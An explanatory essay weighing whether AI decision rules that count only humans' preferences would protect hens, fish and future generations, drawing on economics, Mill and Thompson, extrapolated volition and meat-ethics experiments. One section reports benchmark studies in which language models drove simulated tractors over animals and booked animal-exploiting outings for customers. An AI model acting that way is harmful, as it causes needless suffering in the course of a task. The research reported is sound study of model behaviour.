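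But everyone has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents. A person in the tenth generation is connected to people now alive by 1,024 lines of descent, and the rule adds up the concern along all of them. (If several lines lead to the same ancestor, that ancestor's concern counts once for each line, so the total is the same.) The effective weight is therefore 2ⁿ × aⁿ, or (2a)ⁿ. With a at 0.4, the weight after ten generations is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, roughly a thousand times what any one line provides.

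So a person born 250 years from now would count for about a tenth as much as a hermit alive today. A discount rate of 0.9 percent a year, slightly below the lowest rate Robinson cited for people's own time preferences, would have the same effect. This is quite a good result for a defender of the reply, but it depends heavily on a. At 0.5, the weight stays at 1 for ever. At 0.6, the tenth generation counts for more than 6, and later ones for more still. At that value, a parent of two would also have a total concern for them of more than 1, which breaks the condition for a single answer if the generations never end.

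Estimates from behaviour, by contrast, suggest a low weight. Eden uses a figure of 0.067 for how much people care about their children's lifetime utility from consumption, relative to their own. It comes from Juan Carlos Cordoba, who reasoned that parents keep having children until another child would add no more to their utility than it costs to raise. Eden's model gives each child a single parent, so 0.067 replaces 2a. After ten generations, the effective weight would be about two parts in a trillion.

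That figure shouldn't settle the matter. Part of it reflects ordinary impatience, since it includes a discount of 2 percent a year over the 25 years between parent and child. It is also based on what people do for their own children, though some people care about other people's children too. When they do, a family that saves for its children also pleases its neighbours, just as A's gift to C pleased B, but no family takes this into account when deciding how much to save. Eden cites a finding that this wider concern brings the social discount rate below the market interest rate.

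The chain also has a weakness that remains whatever the value of *a*. Concern can reach a person in the tenth generation only through that person's own parents. If those parents do not love their child, the child's effective weight is zero, however devoted earlier generations were. The protection that living people can give a child born in 2275 would therefore depend on the feelings of two people who have not yet been born.

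Living people could avoid this by caring about distant generations directly. *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2017) presents an axiomatic model of such concern, in which each generation cares about the total utility of every later one. Fels and Zeckhauser's model shares this feature and shows how much difference it can make.

In a simple case of Fels and Zeckhauser's model, which treats each generation as one person, each generation gives the next one's utility a weight of 0.4, the one after that 0.4², and so on. The tenth generation's stated weight is only about 0.0001. But the present generation also cares about the nine generations in between, each of which cares about the tenth. As a result, it in effect gives the tenth generation's well-being about 0.054 times the weight it gives its own, some 500 times the stated figure. If the 0.4 became 0.5, these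 effective weights would stop declining, and above 0.5 they would grow with distance, so Fels and Zeckhauser conclude that models of this kind make sense only within limits.

### Counting future generations directly as well

A rule can count both future people's own utility and how living people feel about them. Eden sets out the simplest case, with one generation of parents and one of children. If parents give their children's utility a weight of β and the rule adds a direct weight, the children's effective weight is the sum of the two.

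With β at 0.067 and no direct weight on the children's utility, the rule implies a discount rate of about 10 percent a year. If the children's utility also counts directly, at half the weight of the parents', the total weight rises to 0.567 and the discount rate falls to just over 2 percent. Direct weight alone would lower the rate to just under 3 percent, so the parents' concern adds rather little once the children's utility counts directly.

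Farhi and Werning (2007), in *Inequality and Social Discounting*, found that giving future generations direct weight in social welfare can also change a society's long-run outcome. In their model, parents care about their children's welfare, and people's needs vary in ways that nobody else can observe. If social welfare depends only on the first generation's welfare, efficiency requires inequality to grow without bound while everyone's consumption falls towards zero. If later generations also receive some direct weight, society discounts the future less than parents do, even if that weight shrinks towards zero for the most distant generations.

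The disaster in the first case comes from a rule that efficiently carries out the founders' wishes and counts nobody else's, even though the parents in the model care about their descendants. The model leaves out most of what real governments do. Still, anyone who claims that living people's concern will at least protect future people from the worst outcomes has to explain why it doesn't do so here.

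Eden argues that Farhi and Werning's approach leaves out the dead. Living people's love for their children gives the children extra weight, but the living also had parents who loved them. If the rule still counts those parents' preferences after they die, the living get the same boost as their children, so the two boosts cancel out. Eden checked this against population figures from prehistory to the distant future. When all generations' utilities count equally, ignoring family love changes the discount rate by at most a hundredth of a percentage point a year.

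Fels and Zeckhauser defend counting what the dead wanted. They argue that people who expect later generations to ignore their wishes will be less happy while they live, so everyone may gain from a promise to respect those wishes. Eden finds that if the preferences of the dead are left out, family love matters more in the short run. It lowers the discount rate over the next 25 years by about a quarter of a percentage point if generations count equally, and by about two points if the rule discounts later generations' utility by 10 percent a year. Over very long periods, family love still makes almost no difference.

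These results all assume that future people have substantial direct weight. Eden also considers what happens if that weight shrinks faster from one generation to the next than parental concern does. The long-run discount rate then depends only on how much parents care. A rule that counts only living humans is the extreme case, because it gives future people no direct weight. If parents' concern is as weak as the 0.067 estimate suggests, and people care about later generations only through the chain of parental concern, such a rule will keep discounting the future by about 10 percent a year.

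## Protection that depends on whom people happen to care about

If the egg region's residents stopped caring about hens, the authority would, by its own rule, be right to choose cages. Critics raise two objections to this, and answering one may leave the other unanswered.

The *contingency* objection concerns what would have happened if people had cared less. Suppose the residents care a great deal and the authority moves every hen to a barn. The critic still thinks the authority should have done so because cages hurt hens, not because a million people would have minded otherwise. The *parochialism* objection concerns how people care now. *Parochial concern* favours those who are near, similar, familiar or related, so some beings receive plenty of it and others hardly any. If people became kinder and more even-handed, the parochialism objection would go away, but the contingency objection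 would remain.

Defenders can dismiss part of the contingency objection by pointing out that a decision rule isn't a theory of right and wrong. A speed limit can work well without explaining why it is bad to run people over. But anyone who uses a rule needs some way to tell when it has gone wrong. People can check a speed limit against the number of deaths. If the residents' concern halves and the hens go back to cages, however, the authority has no grounds for calling this a mistake, because it is still following the residents' wishes.

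### Fathers, husbands and votes

In 1820 the philosopher James Mill used a version of the indirect route to decide who should vote. His essay *Government* defended elections because people with unchecked power over others will use it for their own benefit. But he wrote that anyone whose interests were already included in someone else's "may be struck off without inconvenience" (as reproduced by Liberty Fund). He thought this applied to children because of their parents, and to women because almost all of them had a father or husband whose interests included theirs.

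William Thompson answered him in an 1825 book, *Appeal of One Half the Human Race, Women*. *Feminist Political Theory without Apology* (2020) credits the book jointly to Thompson and Anna Doyle Wheeler, both Irish-born socialists and feminists, and Thompson describes most of it as their joint property in his introduction.

The *Appeal* accuses Mill of contradicting himself. If it is foolish to trust men with unchecked power over other men, it is odd to trust them with unchecked power over women. And if men do look after women without any check, Mill's argument for giving men the vote fails, since rulers might look after men in the same way.

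Thompson also thinks Mill had his facts wrong. Mill's "almost all" leaves out widows, women who never marry, and many who haven't married yet, whom Thompson puts at between a sixth and a quarter of all adults. These women would be denied the vote because other women have husbands or fathers. As an analogy, Thompson imagines Mill meeting a dozen smugglers on a walk and being arrested with them. The judge finds that almost all of the thirteen are guilty, so he sentences all of them to transportation.

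Women with fathers were not much better off. A father usually shared his work and pleasures with his sons, so he sympathized more with their interests than with his daughters', yet nobody argued that this sympathy made votes unnecessary for adult sons. Thompson thought that people feel less sympathy for those who resemble them less and are more tempted to abuse those who can't resist, and both points apply more strongly to hens than to daughters.

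So far the objection is that men's concern doesn't reach every woman, and Mill could have answered it if fathers were kinder and no women were widowed. But the *Appeal* also questions whether men and women having the same interests would justify taking political rights away from either. If a husband's vote protects his wife because they have the same interests, her vote would protect him just as well, and Thompson considers the case for giving the vote only to women. Few husbands would have accepted that, however loving their wives. People want their own interests to count even when they have no particular reason to fear neglect.

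A defender of the reply can point out that women are able to vote and hens aren't. Thompson was content to leave children without votes until they could use them for somebody's benefit, but he denied that children's interests were the same as their parents'. If they were, no society would need laws to protect children from their parents. Someone can therefore be unable to vote and still need more protection than other people's affection provides. Few people today would want a baby's pain to count only as far as somebody loved the baby.

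Moret makes a similar comparison in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, using Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He imagines one version that extrapolates only men's wishes, and another that extrapolates only those of the chief executive whose laboratory builds the AI. Women, or everybody except the executive, would then count only as far as the people included cared about them after reflection. Those people might come to care about everyone equally, but Moret thinks the chance that they wouldn't is too great, so people should reject both versions if they could have the ordinary one. He thinks the same reasoning counts against extrapolating only humans' wishes.

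He also thinks the danger is worse for animals. People tend to care most about those close and similar to them, and the people left out of a men-only rule are far more like men than hens are like humans. Humans' treatment of animals so far matters too. If men had kept women in factory-farm conditions and killed nearly all of them before adulthood, hardly anyone would trust women's future to men's considered wishes.

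This is an argument about risk, so it doesn't quite establish the contingency objection. To test that objection, suppose a perfectly reliable forecaster guarantees that the chief executive would, on reflection, give everyone equal weight. Many people would still refuse, because they think nobody should hold that position over them, however benevolent. But a hen doesn't resent a benevolent master, so this complaint applies poorly to hens, if at all. For hens, the case against depending on human kindness rests mostly on how reliable that kindness is and how widely it extends.

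### Whom people favour

The psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 1,122 US citizens how far they agreed with six statements, including one that humans have the right to use animals however they want. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more willingness to put humans first, the average was about 3.6, slightly on the animals' side of the midpoint. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports this figure alongside two experiments in which people had to choose whom to save and looked much less even-handed.

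In one experiment, 296 US citizens read about two individuals dying of the same illness, with enough medicine for only one. Each was a human or a chimpanzee with either high or low mental ability, and all had the same capacity to suffer. Participants always favoured a human over a chimpanzee, even when the chimpanzee was just as capable, so mental ability can't be the whole explanation. But people may have been thinking of a human's longer life, or of the family left behind. Someone who would save the human might also still object to hurting the chimpanzee, so the experiment is better evidence of how people weigh deaths than of how they weigh pain.

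The other experiment, by Wilks and colleagues, used two sinking boats, one carrying people and the other dogs or pigs, in numbers from one to a hundred. The 224 adults favoured humans far more strongly than the 249 children, aged five to nine. If people learn this preference as they grow up, a different upbringing might have given them a different one, as the contingency objection says. But adults may simply understand better how much is lost when a person dies.

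People also distinguish between kinds of animals, and they do so differently across societies. Some societies eat dogs, horses or kangaroos, and others find this repugnant. A dog's welfare may therefore, in effect, get very different weight in different countries, even though the dog's capacity to feel is the same.

Jotautaitė and colleagues cite more than 70 billion farm animals slaughtered each year, frequently without stunning, and over 100 billion farmed fish. Many shoppers know little about how these animals live, so the numbers don't directly measure concern, but they show how thinly any fixed amount of it would have to be spread. If each of the world's eight billion people had a total concern of 0.1 to share among the farmed fish killed in a year, each fish would have an effective weight of at most 0.008. Fish are a reasonable first example for a critic looking for animals that lack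 even safety from the worst treatment, since they can't cry out and people buy them by weight.

There is less evidence about descendants. The estimate of 0.067 for parental concern doesn't cover strangers' children, for whom most parents would surely do less. But favouring one's own descendants matters less for later generations, because families mix and a distant descendant has many ancestors alive today.

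The boundary of the base, the group of people whose preferences are counted, blurs more slowly. If an authority counts only its own region's residents, a child born across the border in 2150 may have no ancestors among them. A hen born in 2150 will have no human ancestors at all, so whichever people are counted, her protection has to come from those who care about animals they will never meet, or about descendants who will themselves care about animals.

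### Harms that arrive late

Some philosophers have hoped that family love would protect the future. Rawls assumed in 1971 that the people who choose principles of justice would care about their immediate descendants, and John Passmore wrote in 1974 of a "chain of love" in which each generation cares for the next. Such a chain works well against gradual harms. If a river gets a little dirtier every decade, each generation can see what it is leaving its children and has a motive to clean it up.

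Critics responded with examples of harms that skip nearer generations and fall on later ones. Suppose the egg region has to bury toxic waste. Cheap drums will hold for 300 years and then leak, poisoning the water, while better drums would last forever. However much people living now love their children and grandchildren, they can still buy the cheap drums, because nobody they love will drink the poisoned water. At 25 years to a generation, eleven generations can each pass on clean water to their children before the poison reaches the twelfth.

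How well this chain of concern protects later generations depends a lot on whether anyone in between can still fix the problem. If the eleventh generation can dig up the drums, it will want to do so for its children's sake. If nobody can move the drums once they are in the ground, only the generation that buries them can prevent the harm, and that generation is the furthest from the victims.

Concern that passes down the chain of parents protects later generations better. If each generation's effective weight is 0.8 times that of the one before, the twelfth generation has a weight of about 0.07. The authority would then buy the cheap drums unless the poison did over fourteen times as much harm as the savings did good. If that multiplier is 0.067 instead of 0.8, the authority would buy them almost regardless of how much harm the poison did.

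The authority would even have a reason to pay to delay the harm. If a contractor offers to make 50-year drums last for 300 years, the authority should count this as a large improvement, though just as many people will drink the water and become just as ill. This is like planting hedges around the cage sheds, except that distance in time hides the victims.

Rawls later dropped the assumption that people care about their descendants. He instead asked what rate of saving people would want earlier generations to have followed. This approach protects distant generations whether or not anyone cares about them.

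### Beings nobody has noticed

A cave under the region may contain a species of blind fish that no human has ever seen. If the authority floods the cave to make a reservoir, no resident will be upset. These fish can be protected by a general concern for animals, but not by affection for particular ones, such as dogs, pandas or one famous hen. A resident who wants no animal to suffer needlessly doesn't get what she wants if the fish die in agony, even if she never hears about them.

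Direct standing wouldn't save the fish either if nobody knew they were there, but it would give the authority a reason to look. An authority that has to count every animal's interests makes a mistake if it floods the cave, so it should check for animals first. If it counts only residents' preferences, it has that reason to check only when enough residents have a general concern for animals.

People may also notice a being and doubt that it has a mind. Moret thinks that any being with a non-negligible chance of being *sentient*, meaning able to have good or bad experiences, should count directly. He worries, among other things, that an advanced AI could accidentally create suffering subprograms while doing its work. People are unlikely to care about a subprogram, so if one could suffer, relying on human concern would protect it poorly.

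### What language models pick up from people

A machine built to respect human preferences has to learn them from what people write and choose, so it may pick up people's favouritism along with their concern. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) argued that language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, reproduce the stereotypes and euphemisms about animals in the text they learn from. These models don't add up living people's preferences as Russell's machine would, so their bias doesn't show that his rule is biased, but it does suggest how a machine could go wrong in applying it.

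Jotautaitė and colleagues gave 17 models 1,003 first-person statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classed 86 percent of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but only 34 percent as morally wrong. They condemned fur much more often than meat (49 percent against 28 percent), roughly as Western societies do. In a smaller test, four models had to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal. They went along with the sentence about 59 percent of the time when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused 95 percent of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin.

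That looks a lot like inherited favouritism, but other results in the same study fit that explanation less well. In the sinking-boat dilemmas, seven models nearly always saved one human rather than a hundred animals, a stronger preference than human adults showed. In the illness dilemmas, the same models were indifferent between a human and an equally capable chimpanzee, and five of them chose the chimpanzee when it was the more capable. If the models had simply copied human attitudes, they wouldn't be harsher on animals than people are in one set of dilemmas and fairer to them in the other. Their answers may also reflect the training in how to answer that companies give models after they have learned from text, or earlier exposure to these questionnaires.

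Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, since renamed ANIMA, scores the reasoning in a model's answers. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes the test as having 26 questions that cover 13 ethical dimensions, including whether the model avoids giving some animals less care because of their species, familiarity or usual uses. GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 out of 1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.65.

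*An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark ANIMA* tested five versions of a single model, including one instructed to oppose speciesism and another instructed to be an orthodox follower of Descartes, who thought animals were machines. The benchmark ranked the versions correctly but scored them all between about 0.56 and 0.84, so 0.65 does not mean "65 percent fair". Some of the grading is also open to dispute. Haiku lost marks for saving a wild boar rather than a farmed pig on ecological grounds, and one reader saw no prejudice in that choice.

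Sentient Futures has published no human scores for comparison, so its results can't show whether a model is more biased than the people it learned from. But they suggest that developers can change what a model learns. The score of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 0.555 to 0.723 after extra training on 3,000 pieces of synthetic data.

Models may act differently from how they talk. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drove tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used 2 units of fuel from a tank of about 200. All nine drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points, and they hit more boars than pigs. So farm animals fared comparatively well here, although they had fared badly in the sentence test. The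 most likely explanation may be that the models were protecting the farmer's property. Thompson similarly thought that men who were kind at home and brutal in politics had merely extended their selfishness to whatever was theirs, "women, children, horses, and furniture".

The instructions mattered far more than the species. When the briefing listed morality among the things the crew would be scored on, five of six models that reason before answering drove over fewer than 6 percent of the animals. Without that item, all six drove over more than 84 percent. What these models have learned about animals from human writing is nothing like a fixed caring coefficient.

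*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing inheritance. Ten models booked outings for customers who never mentioned animals, in 13 scenarios that each included at least one option that exploits animals. The best model avoided those options 64.7 percent of the time and the others between 19 and 40 percent, while booking at random would have avoided them 65 percent of the time. These figures overstate the models' indifference to animals, because the researchers wrote the harmful option to be the closest match to what the customer asked for. It is also unknown how human travel agents would have done in the same scenarios.

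The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time, but avoided camel rides in Morocco only 2 percent of the time. They tended to do better where animal welfare made up a larger share of public discussion of the activity, with a rank correlation of 0.58. One would expect this if models pick up concern for whichever animals the public happens to care about, and camels have had less publicity than dolphins. The result is only suggestive, because there were just 13 scenarios and the models' training data could not be seen.

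### Whether all protection depends on somebody's care

Defenders have a good answer to these objections, which is that direct standing also depends on human concern. Hens can't grant themselves standing, so a legislature grants it only if enough humans care about hens, or about justice, to vote for it. Pigou's trustee for the unborn likewise stays in office only while living people maintain the office. Direct standing therefore only adds procedure to the indirect route, and no rule can protect a being that nobody cares about at all.

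Under both routes people have to care about animals, but with direct standing they have to care only when they set the rule, while under the indirect route they have to care at every decision. Suppose a film about cages makes the average resident willing to pay $25 a year for barns, and after a year the figure drops to $10 and stays there. Under the indirect route, the hens get barns for one year and then go back to cages. If the residents instead decide, while the film is still on their minds, to count the hens' own interests in the sum at the $40 million that equal consideration would give them, the benefit of barns outweighs the $20 million saving from cages every year, even when hardly anyone is thinking about hens.

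People can also care in a more general way. The indirect route protects the blind fish only if people's concern extends to them when the authority decides about the cave. A legislature that gives standing to every animal able to feel pain can protect the fish without having heard of them or liking them. This matters a good deal for fish and subprograms, which people may not like.

Even when people chose to create a protection, their continuing wishes need not be the reason to respect it. Someone who chooses to make a promise still has a reason to keep it after losing interest. All-male parliaments voted to give women the vote, so women once depended on men's willingness to share power. But a woman's vote now counts just as much in a town where the men dislike her. Thompson doubted that anything except equal political rights could give women this kind of security, and the history of women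 relying on fathers and husbands supports his view.

Winning legal protection once is not quite enough for hens. Women can use their votes to defend their right to vote, but hens depend on humans to keep inspecting barns and taking offenders to court, and a later majority can repeal the cage ban. Still, enforcing the ban takes a few people doing their jobs, not a million people feeling sympathetic. Residents who want the cages back also have to propose it openly, whereas if protection depends only on residents' preferences, hens can lose it just because residents lose interest.

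A more serious difficulty is that people may set the rule at a time when they care little. If the residents had fixed the weight given to the hens' interests in one of the $10 years, it would have stayed at that level, whereas the indirect route would have raised it as soon as people cared more. Russell counts it in favour of his proposal that his machines would adapt in this way. Adapting is an advantage if human concern for animals is mostly growing, but a drawback if that concern comes and goes.

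Moret argues that the designers of a powerful AI must decide who has standing before they switch it on, because they can't leave that question to the machine. A defender can't avoid this decision by leaving hens out. Designers who count only living humans have also decided that hens have no standing, and that decision depends on how much they happened to care about hens at the time.

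## Whether better-informed people would care enough

Defenders can accept nearly everything critics say about how people feel now. Many residents of the egg region have never seen a cage shed, and some believe that hens feel very little. Others have never wondered why they care about dogs but not pigs. If the authority counted what residents would want after learning the facts and thinking them over, much of this ignorance and bias would no longer affect the total.

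Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is the most ambitious version of this repair. Arbital lists three ways it would improve on a person's present wishes: the person would know more facts, consider more arguments and understand themselves better. Someone who learns that the fridge holds lemonade but no orange juice, for example, would bring a thirsty friend the lemonade. Arbital's example of better self-understanding is someone who thinks they want green shoes outlawed out of the goodness of their heart. If they saw a printout of their own emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and they would change their mind. A resident who says that hens don't mind cages might learn from a similar printout that she believes it because she likes cheap eggs.

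### If people ought to care, they will

Arbital's first reason for extrapolating only humans, and leaving out other mammals, is an argument with four steps:

1. People who build mammals' wishes into the AI now might be wrong to do so, and the AI would then be stuck with their mistake.
2. If humans ought to care about mammals, then humans who knew more and had thought longer would decide to, and the AI would act on that decision.
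3. If those humans would not decide to, the case for including mammals was mistaken.
4. So leaving mammals out costs them nothing that they ought to have, while including them risks a permanent error.

Steps 2 and 3 make the same claim, though step 2 sounds more hopeful. "If caring is right, informed people would care" is logically equivalent to "if informed people wouldn't care, caring isn't right". Both steps come from a theory of what "right" means, on which a person ought to do whatever they would want after extrapolation. Nothing in the argument supports a prediction that people are kind underneath, although a reader may take step 2 that way.

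Under this theory, cruelty would not become right even if a drug in the water made everyone enjoy hurting hens. The word "right", as people use it today, refers to what they would want on reflection with their present minds, and the drug would give them different minds. Critics worry that people might not care much about hens even with their present minds and all the facts, in which case the theory implies that hens don't matter much.

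People who think a hen's pain matters regardless of what anyone wants will reject this theory. They may still see some value in extrapolation, since people who know more and reason better tend to get closer to the truth on other subjects. But on their view, step 2 is a prediction about human beings that needs evidence, and step 3 is false, because extrapolated humans who did not care about hens being caged would be wrong. Moret notes that if moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants, extrapolation would not necessarily arrive at them, and he says the same of his own proposal to extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being.

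The theory defines "right" separately for each speaker, which is a problem even for people who accept it. If a resident would want the hens freed after full reflection, she is correct to say that they ought to be free. She is still correct if most other residents would want something else and the AI therefore doesn't free them. Arbital comes close to granting this when it imagines that 90 percent of people, properly extrapolated, would let others create artificial people and hurt them. It says that outcome would not be "righter" from the point of view of the other 10 percent, and the same reasoning applies to a minority who would free the hens.

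Arbital also concedes that this reason, taken alone, would equally support extrapolating only the people who build the AI. They might be wrong to include the rest of humanity, and their own considered wishes could always add everyone else later. To block this, Arbital relies on a further reason, about fairness among people who might otherwise fight over the AI. (It has another, about how strange animals' extrapolated wishes might be.)

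Moret also disputes step 1. He would include any being that might be sentient, because some chance of harming it is worse than none. Both sides fear a permanent mistake, which would harm humans if hens were wrongly given a say and hens if they were wrongly denied one. Extrapolated humans could correct the mistake of wrongly excluding hens, but only if they cared enough to, which the critic doubts.

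### Whether favouritism would survive reflection

Moret predicts that better-informed people would care too little. He expects that even after long thought in ideal conditions, humans would probably extend less concern to other species than almost any group of humans would extend to the rest of humanity. He admits that nobody knows how extrapolation would turn out, but he thinks some guesses are better than others, and he bases his on people's present favouritism and their treatment of farmed animals.

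How much this evidence proves depends on why people behave as they do. If shoppers buy eggs from caged hens because they have never seen a cage, their purchases are a poor guide to their considered wishes, since extrapolation would remove their ignorance. But if they already know roughly what happens and mind only a little, there is no such ignorance to remove.

People might keep favouring their own kind however much they learned. A mother who knew everything about other people's children would still love her own more, and few people would call that a failure of reflection. Favouring one's own species could be like her love, or it could be like a prejudice that weakens when questioned. Nobody has observed what a fully informed person would prefer, but researchers have had students think about animals for an hour and then tracked what they bought for lunch.

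### An hour's thought about meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) disagreed about what their experiment in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* would show. Cokelet and Singer, who had both taught the ethics of eating meat, expected students to buy less meat after a class on the subject. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

Researchers assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, to one of two topics. One group read a ten-page article by James Rachels, which argues that people's enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering of farmed animals. They also received a link to an optional film advocating vegetarianism and discussed the argument for 50 minutes. The other group did the same with material on giving to charity.

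In a questionnaire sent about a week later, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. They looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out small snacks and drinks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group.

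So Cokelet and Singer were right, but the class turned hardly anyone vegetarian. Among the students who bought the least meat afterwards, the researchers found only two clear vegetarians, one of whom had bought no meat before the class either. Meat purchases fell mostly because many students cut down a little. Students' opinions correlated only weakly with their purchases (−0.13). When the researchers gave students a $10 voucher for a restaurant that advertised its vegan dishes, 90 percent of those who used it in each group chose meat or fish. Only a third of students used the voucher, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

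The same three researchers then repeated the experiment with 730 students, half of whom watched the film in class. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports that agreement rose from 37 to 54 percent. Meat's share of the larger purchases fell from 51 to 42 percent, while students who hadn't taken the class bought as much meat as before. The receipts covered only 113 of the students taught, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

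The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions, though it may have added to the effect on their purchases. This is encouraging for a defender who wants concern to come from argument rather than shock. Every teacher who led a discussion of meat in the first experiment was a vegetarian, but in the second, opinions also shifted among students whose teachers said they ate meat themselves.

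If reflection raised what the egg region's residents would pay in the same proportion as it raised agreement in the first experiment, from 29 to 43 percent, the average would go from $15 to about $22, and the hens would get barns. If it raised what they would pay only in proportion to the fall in meat purchases, the average would be about $17, and the hens would stay in cages. Neither change measures what anyone would pay, and both averages are far below the $40 that equal consideration implies. But whether the hens get barns could easily depend on whether the authority goes by what reflective people say or by what they buy.

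Reflection can also leave people less willing to make sacrifices. The charity group had read an article by Singer arguing that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a life. Afterwards, they reported a weaker intention to avoid such spending than the meat group did. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the readers may have reacted against the challenge, or may have seen more vividly how much they would have to give up. The second explanation is more awkward for a defender, because a better-informed person would also know what she would sacrifice by helping. For example, a resident who learns how badly caged hens live may also realize how much she would miss cheap eggs.

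Changes of this kind can also fade. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante in which economics students heard a talk of about 55 minutes on meat's effects on the climate and health. The share of their campus meals with meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. These students had not been thinking about animals, and the philosophy students' change lasted for at least several weeks. But the pandemic prevented the researchers from following the philosophy students for longer.

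### What ethicists say and what they eat

Ethicists have spent far more than an hour thinking about moral questions. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2013) reports a survey in which Schwitzgebel and another philosopher, Joshua Rust, asked professors in the United States about regularly eating the meat of mammals, and whether they had eaten any at their last evening meal.

| | Say it is bad | Ate it at their last evening meal |
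|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other fields | 19% | 45% |

The survey asked about one particular meal because people seemed less likely to misreport that than their general habits (*Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat*, 2009). Ethicists' answers did not differ detectably from those of either of the other groups. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad About All That Meat They Eat*, reports that 78 percent of professors who never ate mammals called eating meat bad, compared with 32 percent of those who sometimes ate them. But among the meat-eaters, those who thought it somewhat bad seemed to eat about as much meat as the rest. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, summarise a series of such studies, in which ethicists behaved no better on average than other professors.

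These professors were not randomly assigned to ethics, so the 60 percent may reflect who enters the field rather than the effect of studying it. Even if years of thought did produce that figure, whether this would help animals depends on which of an ethicist's preferences the extrapolation keeps. If it predicts what better-informed people would choose to eat, this evidence gives little reason to expect a change.

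Yudkowsky's machine would also consider who people wish they were, and many meat-eaters seem to wish they ate differently. In a poll by the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2012), more than half of the meat-eaters who responded said they had ethical doubts about their diet. An ethicist who thinks eating beef is wrong but does it anyway may well want to be someone who doesn't, and may vote for a law that makes everyone stop. A machine that acted on this wish would protect cows much better than the ethicist's own behavior does.

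The other 40 percent of ethicists didn't call eating mammals bad, though they must have heard the arguments. Some may care a good deal about how cattle live and see nothing wrong with eating an animal that has lived well. Others may give animals' interests little weight, and it is hard to say what they have failed to consider.

### How far an hour is from extrapolation

The students read only ten pages, while Arbital's extrapolated humans know everything the AI knows and think as fast as it does. Ethicists' eating habits suggest that the effect of discussion doesn't keep growing at the same rate. If every further hour took another seven percentage points off meat purchases, the students would be vegetarians before the end of the eighth hour. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite a suggestion by Nahmias that professors may have done all their changing as undergraduates. Concern might therefore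 level off after a few hours, or it might keep growing through centuries of thought. The experiments give defenders some reason to expect the first changes to favour hens, but very little idea of what people would eventually want.

How much better-informed people care might also depend on how they learned about and discussed the issue. In the second experiment, students could pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39 percent did, but the figure ranged from 5 percent in one discussion group to 79 percent in another, a wider spread than chance would explain. All the groups had read the same article. One teacher reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

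If residents' considered wishes depend on who speaks first, there may be no single answer to what they would want on reflection, and whoever arranges the reflection has a lot of power over what happens to the hens. Yudkowsky's AI would hold back where extrapolated wishes conflict, which could leave the hens in cages.

### Counting people as they are

Russell wants machines to act on the varied preferences that living humans have now, rather than on a single idealised set. He expects those preferences to change, and thinks future generations may find today's attitudes to the well-being of animals utterly repulsive. The machines he proposes wouldn't act on such a change until it happened.

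This is closer to extrapolation than it sounds, because Russell doesn't equate people's preferences with what they say or do on a given day. Someone who has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, may be wrong about whether they would like it. Russell calls finding out preference *update*, because the person learns more about a preference they already have. In preference *change*, the preference itself becomes different, for some reason other than new evidence about what it was.

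Suppose a resident visits a cage shed and finds that she can't bear it. If the visit revealed a concern for suffering that she had always had, Russell's machine should have been counting it before she went, but if the visit created that concern, the machine should start counting it only now. Russell admits that the two can be hard to tell apart, and in a case like hers it isn't clear what evidence would show which had happened. But the answer could determine whether a million other residents who have never been near a cage shed count as people who care about hens.

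Russell sees no obvious rational basis for changing one's preferences on purpose. A resident who wants cheap eggs, and knows that a visit would make her want barns, has no clear reason to go. He is more comfortable with processes that people enter without expecting to reach any particular view, such as travel, debate or solitary thought. The class on meat doesn't fit that description. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it agree, so good reflection should move students, if at all, towards eating less meat. But a critic can reply that true information about cages also tends to push people one way, and that this is no reason to distrust it.

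Russell also considers going further, with social and educational reforms that would lead people to give more weight to others' welfare. He finds it tempting to use machines for this but urges extreme caution. That seems wise, since whoever ran such a programme would be choosing what everyone else cares about. But caution is worse for the animals that live and die while human preferences change at their own pace.

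### One writer's estimates

Michael Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, gives numerical estimates of how likely extrapolation is to protect animals. An aligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) is, roughly, one that reliably pursues the goals or values people meant it to have. Dickens writes that a decade ago he assumed alignment would involve something like Yudkowsky's proposal, and he felt reasonably confident that extrapolated human values would include the welfare of all sentient beings.

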